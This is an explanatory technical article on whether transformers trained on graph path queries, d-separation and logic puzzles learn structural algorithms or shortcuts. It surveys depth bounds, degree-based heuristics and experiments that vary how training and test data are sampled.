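# Whether neural networks trained on graph reasoning learn structure or shortcuts

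## Graph queries, and what counts as learning the rule

Graph reasoning means answering questions about a set of things and the links between them, such as whether a road leads from one town to another, whether one event causes another through intermediate steps, or whether two measurements still carry information about each other once a third is known. Exact procedures for such questions have existed for decades, and an ordinary computer program can follow them without error. A neural network starts without any procedure. Training changes its many adjustable numbers, called weights, until its answers match the right ones on many example problems. Usually many different rules would fit the examples, including some that follow the links and some that rely on something merely correlated with the right answer, such as the number of links in the problem. Both kinds can score close to 100% on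 new problems from the same source, so the score alone does not show which kind the network has learned.

### Graphs, paths and reachability

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links, called edges, between some pairs of them. In an undirected graph, an edge can be followed in either direction. In a directed graph, each edge is an arrow from one node to another. A path is a sequence of edges, each starting where the last one ended, and a directed path follows every arrow forwards. If no directed path leads from any node back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Most graphs in work on causal questions are DAGs.

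The sentences "A causes B. B causes C. D causes C." describe a graph with four nodes and three arrows, A→B→C←D. The question "Does A cause C?" is then a path query, or reachability question, about whether a directed path leads from A to C. One does, through B. No directed path leads from C to A, so swapping the two names changes the answer. There is also no directed path from A to D, but A and D are connected through B and C if the arrows' directions are ignored. The undirected version of the question, whether a path exists when directions are ignored, is usually called connectivity.

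Transitivity is the rule that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. Applying this rule to the edges until it yields no new pairs gives exactly the pairs joined by a directed path. Getting from one end of a six-node chain to the other takes four applications. The rule can only establish a Yes. Answering No requires the further convention that the sentences list every edge, so any relation the rule cannot derive is false. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) use this convention to label their data in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, where they train a small network on sentences of this kind.

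Matrix arithmetic gives the same answers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents each undirected graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. It also puts a 1 everywhere on the diagonal, as if each node had an edge to itself. Each entry in the k-th power of this matrix counts the walks of k steps between two nodes, where a step may stay at the same node. An entry above zero therefore means that a path of at most k edges exists, and for a graph of n nodes, the n-th power shows which pairs are connected. The method also works for directed graphs. In the four-node example, the entry for A to C is 0 in the matrix itself and 1 in its square, because of the single walk A–B–C, while the entry for A to D is 0 in every power. The power needed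 depends on the graph's diameter, the longest shortest-path distance between two connected nodes, so a large graph with many edges may need only a low power.

### d-separation

Unlike path queries, which are about what leads to what, d-separation queries are about which variables carry information about which others. Each node stands for a variable, a quantity that can take different values. A query names two variables and a conditioning set, which consists of other variables whose values are already known. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, describes the test as tracing paths, this time without regard to the direction of the arrows.

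A node M in the middle of a path can sit in a chain (→M→), a fork (←M→) or a collider (→M←). A chain or fork lets information through unless M is in the conditioning set. A collider blocks information unless the conditioning set contains M or one of its descendants, which are the nodes that can be reached from M by a directed path. One blocking node is enough to block a path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the conditioning set d-separates them.

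In the graph X→M←Y with one more arrow, M→D, suppose X is whether a sprinkler ran, Y whether it rained, M whether the pavement is wet, and D whether it is slippery. These variables come from an example in Galles and Pearl's *Axioms of causal relevance* (1997). The only path between X and Y goes through M.

With an empty conditioning set, the path between X and Y is blocked, because M is a collider and neither M nor its descendant D is in the set. X and Y are therefore d-separated, and learning whether the sprinkler was on does not change the probability of rain. Conditioning on M opens the path, so X and Y are no longer d-separated. If the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, and learning that it was on makes rain less likely, an effect called "explaining away". Conditioning on D also opens the path, because a slippery pavement is evidence of a wet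 one. D is not on the path between X and Y, so a rule that inspected only the nodes along the path would get this case wrong.

Galles and Pearl's graph has a fifth variable, the season, with arrows to both the sprinkler and the rain, which adds a fork. X and Y are now connected given nothing, separated given the season, and connected again given the season and D. Adding variables to the conditioning set can therefore either separate two nodes or connect them. Directed paths are simpler, because a set of nodes that cuts every directed path from X to Y still cuts them all when it gains more nodes. d-separation is also the larger task, since deciding whether a collider is open requires its own path query, from the collider to the members of the conditioning set.

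### What a path query has to do with causation

In these tasks, the network receives a finished graph. It does not have to determine from experiments or data which arrows belong in the graph, which is much of the difficulty of causal research. Papers often describe the tasks as causal reasoning, and the sentences use the word "causes", but replacing it with "is upstream of" throughout a set of path queries would not change any correct answer.

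What connects paths to causes is a theorem. In Galles and Pearl's framework a causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation fixes the variable's value from its direct causes and some background conditions. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. To intervene on X, written do(x), is to delete the equation for X and set X to the value x. X is causally irrelevant to Y, with Z held fixed, if

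P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x′), do(z))

for all values x, x′, y and z. In words: once Z is fixed, moving X from one value to another never changes the probability of Y.

If no directed path leads from X to Y, changing X cannot affect Y. This holds without special assumptions, but inferring an effect from a path requires one, which Galles and Pearl call stability. A model is stable if all its irrelevances follow from which variables appear in which equations, so that they hold whatever form the equations take. Galles and Pearl prove that in a stable model, X is irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y. With nothing held fixed, X affects Y exactly when a directed path leads from X to Y. Causation in such a model is therefore transitive, as paths are.

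Without stability, transitivity can fail. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells Hesslow's 1976 example. Birth control pills (X) affect the risk of thrombosis (Y) directly, and they also prevent pregnancy (Z), which is a cause of thrombosis. Leaving random noise aside, suppose Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX. Substituting gives Y = (αβ − γ)X, so if γ equals αβ, the two effects cancel. The pills affect pregnancy and pregnancy affects thrombosis, but taking the pills does not change the risk of thrombosis.

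A variable can fail to affect another even when only one path connects them, so cancellation between two routes is not required. Galles and Pearl give a model with one chain, X→W→Y, in which X and a background condition U are each 0 or 1, W = X + 2U, and Y is 1 if W is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. When U is 0, W is 0 or 1, so Y stays at 0. When U is 1, W is 2 or 3, so Y stays at 1. Changing X always changes W, and a large enough change in W changes Y, but changing X never changes Y. The model does not count as stable because X would affect Y if the threshold were lowered from 1 to 0 (when U is 0, Y would then equal X).

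Philosophers also dispute whether causation between single events is transitive. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. David Lewis had defined causation as transitive; Hitchcock sides with those who object. Work on formal causal graphs can stipulate transitivity. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) takes it as an axiom, and Vashishtha and colleagues assume stability to ensure it. A network that answers "Yes, A causes C" on their data is right under that assumption. In the pill example, the same answer would be right about the graph but wrong about the overall effect of the pills.

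The sprinkler example also shows when each kind of query applies. Turning the sprinkler on can change only the variables downstream of it, wetness and slipperiness, which a path query can identify. Seeing that it is on also gives an observer information about the season, and through the season about the rain, so d-separation is needed to determine what an observation can be informative about.

### Transformers, and where the graph is

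Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a node name or the word "causes", and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position assigns weights to other positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to its own vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that in models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector rather than overwriting it, so later layers can still use what an early layer computed. *Understanding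 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, describes this running total as a shared communication channel called the residual stream.

*Sightline* (2026) builds on a fact that is important for graph problems, which is that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. In "A causes B. B causes C.", the two edges are in different sentences, so attention has to bring them together before any position can hold the conclusion that A leads to C. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass allows only a limited number of these steps, however long the chain in the question.

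That description assumes the graph is in the prompt, where each problem comes with its own edges and the network has to use a graph it may not have seen before. The graph can instead be stored in the weights. In that case, training repeatedly presents the edges of one fixed graph, and the test question names only nodes. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) makes the same distinction, between in-context and in-weights learning.

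*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares in-prompt and in-weights graphs on one task. The graph is a path-star, a tree whose equally long branches meet only at the root, and the network has to produce the path from the root to a given leaf. In the older, in-prompt version, each problem lists the edges of a new path-star, with the node names and the order of edges shuffled. In the in-weights version, the network memorises the edges of one very large path-star, is trained on whole paths to some of the leaves, and is then tested on other leaves, whose paths it has seen only as individual edges. Transformers fail the in-prompt version even on small graphs but succeed at the in-weights version on massive ones, so a finding about one version does not carry over to the other. Success in the in-prompt version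 can show that a network handles new graphs, whereas success in the in-weights version can show only that it answers new questions about the graph it has memorised.

### What "learned the structure" can mean

One meaning of learning the rule is answering every problem in a stated domain correctly. Ye and colleagues apply this standard to each graph, calling a network perfect only if it is right about every pair of nodes. This is much stricter than average accuracy. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs, so a network that got 99% of pairs right, with its errors scattered at random, would be perfect on only about 15% of such graphs. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) fixes a domain of small logic puzzles, with 5 to 30 statements and at most six steps of reasoning, in which the network must decide whether a query follows from given facts and if–then rules.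 (If every rule has one condition, the puzzle is a path query, with rules as arrows.) The paper notes that the correct function is the same however one samples puzzles from the domain. A network that has learned it should therefore do equally well whichever sampling method produced the test.

Learning the rule can also mean that the network reaches its answers by a recognisable algorithm, such as taking powers of the adjacency matrix. This is separate from correctness over the domain, and neither implies the other. A large enough lookup table could answer every problem in a finite domain correctly without running a recognisable graph algorithm. A network could also compute matrix powers correctly but stop at the ninth, and so give wrong answers about every pair of nodes ten steps apart. Answers alone can show that a network is not correct over a domain, but finding out how it reaches them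 takes evidence from inside the network, or at least a pattern of errors that only one algorithm would produce.

In the most ambitious sense, learning the rule means that the network can reason about causes in the world. Path queries on given graphs do not test that, for the reasons above, but researchers often write as if they do. Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, define their transitivity task as deciding whether a directed path exists, yet present the results as evidence about causal reasoning. Their experiments provide evidence about whether a network tracks paths, but not about whether it could work out which pill causes which disease.

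Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the range of inputs on which it must be correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It still does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes are moved. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the observer decides which rule is the intended one, and that for complex problems nobody can write that rule down. Graph queries avoid this difficulty because the definition of a path determines the correct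 answer to every problem.

For a graph task, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution and wrong ones on other valid problems of the same task. Suppose every training problem is a chain told in order, like "A causes B. B causes C." The rule "answer Yes if the first node in the question appears in the text before the second" is then always right. But if "D causes C" is added at the end, the rule gives the wrong answer, Yes, to the question of whether A causes D. Other shortcuts use counts, such as the number of edges a node has. Zhang and colleagues found that in one of their datasets a puzzle with more than 40 rules was more likely than not to have the answer True. They argue that some correlation of this kind is unavoidable, because adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer.

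*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense. There, a shortcut is a network that exactly reproduces a step-by-step computation of length T with far fewer than T layers, for example by adding up a whole string of bits at once and checking whether the total is odd. This is a structural solution for inputs of length T, since it is right on all of them. But the networks trained in the paper did badly on lengths they had not seen, so if the domain includes those lengths, they also learned a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

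## Theory of what a transformer can compute and which solution training selects

A network can learn a structural solution only if some setting of its weights computes one. Complexity theory has established much about when such a setting exists, but whether training finds it or a shortcut is a separate question.

### Why path queries need depth

Applying transitivity one edge at a time takes 999 applications to connect the ends of a 1,000-edge chain. Repeatedly squaring the adjacency matrix takes far fewer operations. If a matrix records which nodes lie within m steps of each other, its square records which lie within 2m steps, because any path of at most 2m edges splits into two parts of at most m edges each. Starting from single edges, repeated squaring covers paths of up to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 steps, so ten squarings are enough for the 1,000-edge chain. For a graph of n nodes, about log₂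 n squarings are enough to answer every path query.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, build a transformer that works this way. It has one position for each pair of nodes (i, j) and one for each triple (i, k, j). In one layer, the position for each triple checks whether the network has already found a path from i to k and another from k to j. In the next layer, the position for (i, j) checks whether both paths were found for any k. Every two layers therefore double the length of the paths the network can find. Another 18 layers set up the positions and read out the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

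By this count, 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for any graph of up to 2.1 billion. The construction also uses n³ blank positions as working space, or about 2.1 million for a 128-node graph, so it proves that suitable weights exist but is not a practical design.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer path queries on graphs of every size if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. Such transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve, and the conjecture implies that path queries are outside this class. Under the same conjecture, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer still fails even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the input, or if it writes out intermediate steps whose number grows only logarithmically.

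Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reach logarithmic depth by a different argument. They compare a transformer to a large group of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds, and they show that one attention layer can simulate one round. Known algorithms for such groups can therefore be turned into a transformer that finds the connected components of a graph using a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest diameter of any component. This bound is tighter than one in terms of n, since D can be far smaller.

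Their matching lower bound depends on the conjecture that a group of computers needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes each. It also assumes that the vector at each position is much smaller than the input, because a position that could hold the whole graph could compute the answer by itself. Many experiments use graphs too small for the bound to apply. An undirected graph of 20 nodes has only 190 possible edges, and a vector of 512 numbers can hold them all.

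### How far L layers reach

A logarithmic growth rate does not fix the longest path that a network of, say, two layers can handle. Ye and colleagues find the exact limit for a simplified network, the Disentangled Transformer. It has attention layers but no MLPs, and one position for each node. Write M for the adjacency matrix with 1s on its diagonal, and I for the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each node starts with its own row of I, which identifies it, followed by its own row of M, which lists its neighbours. Stacking these rows gives the starting table h₀ = [I, M], and each layer ℓ then computes

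h_ℓ = [h_{ℓ−1}, (1/n) · ReLU(h_{ℓ−1} W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}ᵀ) · h_{ℓ−1}].

The product inside the brackets scores every pair of nodes using the layer's weight matrix W_ℓ, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. For each node, the layer then sums the rows of all nodes, weighted by their scores. It appends the result to the node's old row rather than adding the two, so the row doubles in length and keeps every intermediate result. At the end, the network sums the blocks of each row and predicts that nodes i and j are connected if their total is positive.

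This network computes matrix powers if every weight matrix is set to the identity. Suppose each node's row marks all the nodes within m steps of it. Two nodes get a positive score if their marked sets overlap, which happens when they are at most 2m steps apart. Each then adds the other's marked set, which extends m steps further. One layer therefore triples the reach from m to 3m, and L layers starting from m = 1 reach 3^L steps. The network is right about every pair of nodes in every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L.

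The proof that no weights do better requires non-negative weights, which prevent later layers from cancelling a positive score, so a false link between two separate parts of a graph persists to the output. Ye and colleagues trace any such link to the few nodes that produced it, copy those nodes and their edges into a new graph, and use the remaining nodes to build a separate path of 3^L + 1 edges. The network makes the same false link in the new graph, so it fails on a graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

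If no layer makes a false link, information travels only along edges, and the distance it covers can at most triple with each layer. A pair of nodes 3^L + 1 steps apart then scores exactly zero, so the network wrongly treats them as unconnected. The argument holds if the graph has enough nodes for both the copied pieces and the long path, and 23 are enough for a two-layer network.

Trained networks became unreliable beyond the same distances, although Ye and colleagues did not force their weights to be non-negative. Two-layer Disentangled Transformers trained on random 24-node graphs were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable on pairs further apart. Three-layer ones trained on 64-node graphs showed the same drop beyond 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer with 512-dimensional vectors, trained on 20-node graphs, also became unreliable beyond nine steps.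 The proof does not cover that network, and its vectors were large enough to hold the whole graph, so its drop in accuracy reflects the solution training found rather than a proven limit.

### An edge part and a degree part

The right answer to a connectivity question does not depend on what the nodes are called. If every layer of a Disentangled Transformer treats all node names alike, its weights can take only a restricted form. The weight matrix consists of n-by-n blocks, and each block must have one value all along its diagonal and one value everywhere else. Ye and colleagues write this as

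W = A⊗I + B⊗J,

where J is a matrix filled with 1s. A and B are small tables with one entry for each block, and the symbol ⊗ means that each entry multiplies its own copy of I or J.

The two terms do different things, which are easiest to see in the first layer. The A⊗I term gives nodes i and k a score built from their entries in I, M and M². That score is zero unless the nodes are at most two steps apart, so this part of the network follows edges. Multiplying a node's row of M by J adds up the row, which gives the node's degree, or number of edges (here including the one to itself). The B⊗J term therefore produces a score of the form

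b₁ + b₂dᵢ + b₃dₖ + b₄dᵢdₖ,

where dᵢ and dₖ are the degrees of the two nodes. Nothing in this expression depends on whether any path joins them.

On random graphs, a high score of this kind is good evidence that two nodes are connected, because nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large part of the graph. The score fails on a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes each, where a clique is a group in which every node has an edge to every other. All the nodes in this graph have the same number of edges, so a pair in different cliques scores exactly as high as a pair in the same clique.

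Which part grows during training depends on the graphs. Suppose the degree part becomes slightly stronger, which raises the score of each pair by some amount D that is never negative. Let φ be the probability of "connected" that the network currently assigns to a pair. The training loss then changes in proportion to

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs),

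averaged over the training graphs. If this is negative, training strengthens the degree part further, and if it is positive, training weakens it.

A connected graph has no unconnected pairs, so the first sum is empty and the graph can only strengthen the degree part. It does so more strongly when φ is small, since the factor (1 − φ)/φ is 99 when φ is 0.01 but only 0.11 when φ is 0.9. If the graph's diameter is at most 3^L, the edge part can bring φ close to 1 for every pair, and the effect fades. If the diameter is larger, the edge part gives the most distant pairs a score of zero however long training lasts. Only the degree part can raise φ for those pairs, so the graph keeps strengthening it.

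Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because any score the degree part gives to a pair in separate components is an error. When nearly all the training graphs are within capacity, connected pairs strengthen the degree part less and less as training proceeds, while pairs in separate components continue to weaken it. Ye and colleagues saw this sequence in a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs. Both parts grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, when even the easy pairs still had a low φ. The degree part then shrank.

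Their theorem on training assumes that the weights are non-negative and have the form A⊗I + B⊗J from the start. It uses a substitute for the usual loss, with φ = 1 − e^(−αz) for a score z and a positive constant α. It also assumes that the penalty outweighs the reward at the weights where training settles. Under these assumptions, the degree part is zero at those weights. This result depends heavily on the last assumption, which can't be checked from the training data alone because it concerns the trained network.

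The experiments relax some of these conditions. Disentangled Transformers with one, two and three layers, trained from random weights without constraints, came close to the form A⊗I + B⊗J. The ordinary two-layer transformer also learned to treat node names almost alike. For ordinary transformers, though, the claim that the training data determine which solution the model learns is supported by experiments but has not been proved.

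### Random graphs, chains and cliques

In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. They used a billion training graphs, each seen once, out of more than 10^57 possible ones, so memorising them could not have helped with new graphs. The networks got every pair of nodes right on nearly all new graphs from the same source, but on almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques.

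Limited capacity cannot explain the failures on chains and cliques. Two layers can handle paths of up to 3² = 9 edges, which is the length of a ten-node chain, and in a clique every pair of nodes is one edge apart. Zhang and colleagues likewise show that BERT, an early language model, has the capacity to solve their logic puzzles. The failure on cliques fits a degree rule especially well, because following a single edge would have given the right answer for every pair.

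A score near zero does not show how many pairs the network got wrong. Each of the two tests also uses only one graph, with its nodes renamed in different ways. A network that treats node names almost alike will tend to pass or fail on all the versions together, so the tests are two demanding cases rather than a broad sample of unfamiliar graphs.

When Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on graphs of diameter nine or less, it succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In the smaller one-layer network, the same restriction raised the edge part's share of the weight matrix, measured by squared size, to nearly 100%. Because nothing else about the networks changed, this is good evidence that the training graphs determine which solution the networks learn.

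Restricting the diameter too far also caused failures. A one-layer network has a capacity of three. When its training graphs had diameters of at most two, it handled the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, and when the limit was four, it did poorly on both. A limit of three gave the best balance, so training needed graphs that used the network's full capacity. A small share of larger graphs did no harm. Networks still answered perfectly on two-chain graphs as long as the edge part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

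The paper's theorem on graphs beyond capacity covers only connected graphs, but almost none of the training graphs in the main experiment were connected. A graph drawn with that experiment's settings has, on average, about four nodes with no edges. If the same mechanism caused the failure, the reward for the degree part must have come from distant pairs within one component of a disconnected graph. The formula above allows for this, but the balance between reward and penalty is then harder to predict.

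Deeper networks also failed when Ye and colleagues trained them on the unrestricted graphs. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19, so none of the training graphs exceeded its capacity. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that training needs graphs with diameters at the network's capacity, and a 20-node graph cannot have a diameter of 27. That would explain the failure, but their direct evidence that training needs such graphs comes from one-layer networks on eight-node graphs.

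### A degree rule in directed graphs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler degree rule in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. They trained a transformer on directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 randomly placed edges, written as a list. In half of the questions, a path of one to four edges led from the first node to the second. In the other half, the two nodes were in separate parts of the graph. The network reached about 80% accuracy, with correct answers for all the connected pairs but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

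Abbe and colleagues then scored a rule that uses only the edges at the two nodes in the question. It outputs "not connected" if the first node has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. The rule is correct on every connected pair, since a path has to leave the first node and enter the second. It is correct on about 82% of all questions, which means it identifies about 64% of the unconnected pairs. That share is high because the graphs are so sparse that more than a third of the nodes have no outgoing edge and more than a third have no incoming edge.

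A similar score alone would not show that the network used this rule, but in almost every case where the network answered "not connected", one of the rule's two conditions held. Abbe and colleagues also tested the network on graphs of the same size made entirely of directed cycles, where every node has exactly one edge in and one edge out. The rule always gives "connected" on such graphs, and so did the network, so it scored 50% on a balanced test. In the easiest version, the two nodes were either opposite each other on a four-node cycle or on separate two-node cycles, so a two-step search would have been enough.

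The paths in the training questions had at most four edges, so long paths do not obviously explain why this network learned a shortcut. The network also had to extract the edges from a list, whereas the networks in Ye and colleagues received each node's neighbours directly. Limiting the diameter of the training graphs may therefore not work for networks that receive graphs as text.

### Training without a shortcut

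Removing the shortcut does not guarantee that a network will learn to follow paths. Abbe and colleagues designed the "cycle task" to rule out degree rules. The graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes, with the two queried nodes n steps apart, or two cycles of n nodes, with one queried node on each. The conjecture that Sanford and colleagues rely on uses the same two kinds of graph. Every node has the same degree, and every graph has the same number of edges. Any group of fewer than n edges also looks the same in both cases, so it gives no information about the answer.

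Networks learned the task for small n, but the number of training steps rose steeply with n. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn it within 100,000 steps once n reached 7 (graphs of only 14 nodes). Networks of 25 and 85 million parameters showed the same kind of growth.

Abbe and colleagues explain this with the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, carry usable information about the answer. For the cycle task it is at least n. For the random graphs it is much lower, because a few tokens can show whether a node has any outgoing edges. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the problems grow.

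They prove part of this conjecture for a variant of the task with one long cycle or three short ones. The proof applies to transformers of moderate size that start from random weights and train by a noisy or limited-precision form of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss. The idea is that renaming nodes produces many versions of the task whose answers are almost unrelated to each other. No single adjustment of the weights helps with many of them, so training gets almost no signal about how to change the weights. Even a network with enough layers to express the solution can therefore have no practical way of learning it from such examples.

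Adding easier examples made a large difference. When Abbe and colleagues mixed cycle tasks of every size from 2 to 7, the network began to learn size 7 within 30,000 steps, whereas a network trained on size 7 alone had learned nothing after 100,000. A network can get usable information from just a few edges of a small cycle, and what it learns carries over to larger ones. Smaller problems also moved training towards following edges in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but they did so by weakening a shortcut, which the cycle tasks did not have.

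### Learning depth-first search with written steps

A network can also write out a search one node at a time before it answers. For the cycle task, Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to list the nodes in order around the cycle from the starting node. If the list returns to the start without reaching the other node, the two are unconnected. Finding the next node takes only a few tokens of the input, so the globality degree falls to 3, and the network learned the task easily. A companion result to their theorem shows that a network with extra room for writing still fails if it gets no guidance on what to write.

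A network trained in this way may still not have learned a general search. Abbe and colleagues trained one on 24-node graphs in which the search took 6 steps. It handled such graphs perfectly but failed on graphs of the same size in which the search took 12. It succeeded on the longer searches when they changed the training to hide the earlier steps, so that each step depended only on the question and the latest node. The total number of steps then no longer mattered, because every step applied the same rule to the same kind of input.

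General directed graphs are harder because a search can reach a dead end or go round in circles. Depth-first search handles both problems. It follows an outgoing edge to a neighbour it has not yet visited or, if there is none, goes back to the node it came from. It stops when it finds the target, or when it has returned to the start and has no unvisited neighbours left to try. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how a two-layer transformer can carry out this procedure and proves that it can learn to do so through training. The paper provides proofs of its theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

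The first layer of their network copies information from the preceding token, so that a single position holds both ends of an edge. The second layer has two attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. One head gives a high score to every node that the current node has an edge to, but cancels that score if the node already appears in the written steps. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network writes down the node with the highest total, so it goes back only when it can't move forward.

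Two layers need far less capacity to do this than one. With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the width and the numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to N² for graphs of N nodes with many edges. With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough. Further layers let the network check, before each move, whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, where k is the number of layers. This gives 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three to six layers. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the reach roughly doubles as layers are added.

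For their result on training, Ma and Sojoudi use only one graph, with its nodes renamed in every possible way. In this graph, a short chain leads to a node with several outgoing edges, and the search has to visit the node at the end of each edge in turn and come back. Training on correct searches of this graph drives the error towards zero on every valid search step in every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with cycles, although the training graph has none.

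The test used 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs. The network learned to choose correctly in all of them, but nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from took about 500 times as much training as the rest.

This is a structural solution on a clearly stated domain, learned from very narrow data. However, the first layer was fixed in advance, as were the second-layer matrices that determine what each head passes on. Training only adjusted which positions each head attends to, starting from specially chosen values. With so much of the search built in, the network had few shortcuts it could learn. The result also does not extend to graphs with more nodes than the network was built for.

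### From theorems to trained networks

A language model that reads "A causes B. B causes C." meets few of these conditions. It receives edges as text, its weights may be negative, and nobody limited its training examples to graphs of a suitable diameter. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction implies that some network with enough layers and working space could answer every path query up to a given size. The work on training gives conditions under which a network will learn to follow edges. Neither result identifies the rule a particular trained model uses.

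The theory predicts how different rules would fail. A network that computes powers of the adjacency matrix should be correct for nodes up to some distance apart and wrong for connected pairs beyond it, regardless of node degree. A network that uses the degree rule from Abbe and colleagues should output "connected" for any two nodes that lie on directed cycles, even when the cycles are separate and have only two nodes each.

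## Controlled experiments that change the sampling or the training signal

Experimenters can test for shortcuts without looking inside the network. The correct rule for a task works on any valid problem, so they can draw the test problems differently from the training problems and see whether accuracy falls. Other experiments keep the problems the same and change what the network is trained to predict, which helps explain why it learns one rule rather than another.

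### One set of puzzles, sampled in two ways

Zhang and colleagues designed their logic puzzles, called SimpleLogic, so that only reasoning should matter. The statements describe one person with adjectives whose meanings are irrelevant to the solution. A puzzle might state that Alice is calm and tidy, give the rules "If calm, then brave" and "If brave and tidy, then proud", and ask whether Alice is proud. Forward chaining solves it by going through the rules repeatedly and adding every conclusion whose conditions all hold. The first pass adds "brave" and the second adds "proud", so this puzzle has a depth of 2. Actual puzzles have up to 120 rules, each with one to three conditions.

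To prove that BERT has the capacity to solve SimpleLogic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector holding its conditions and its conclusion, each with a marker for whether it is proved. In later layers, attention checks whether a fact or another rule has already proved each condition, and the MLP marks the conclusion as proved once all the conditions are. Each of these later layers does one pass of forward chaining. The 12-layer network correctly answered every puzzle of up to ten steps, and SimpleLogic puzzles need at most six.

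They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles sampled in two ways. Uniform sampling would have given almost no variety, because over 99.99% of possible puzzles have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules. Rule-priority sampling first picks the numbers of statements, facts and rules, then fills them in at random and computes the answer. Label-priority sampling starts from the answers. It sorts the statements into levels, marks each one true or false at random, and adds only rules and facts that agree with those marks. Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at every depth from 0 to 6.

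Test accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on whether the two methods matched:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
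| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The network trained on label-priority puzzles did worst on rule-priority puzzles of depth 2 and did better as the puzzles got deeper. A network that chained rules correctly but ran out of layers would do worse as the puzzles got deeper, so a shortage of layers cannot explain the errors.

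After training on both kinds of puzzle, the network did well on both. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-priority method so that puzzles tended to contain more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

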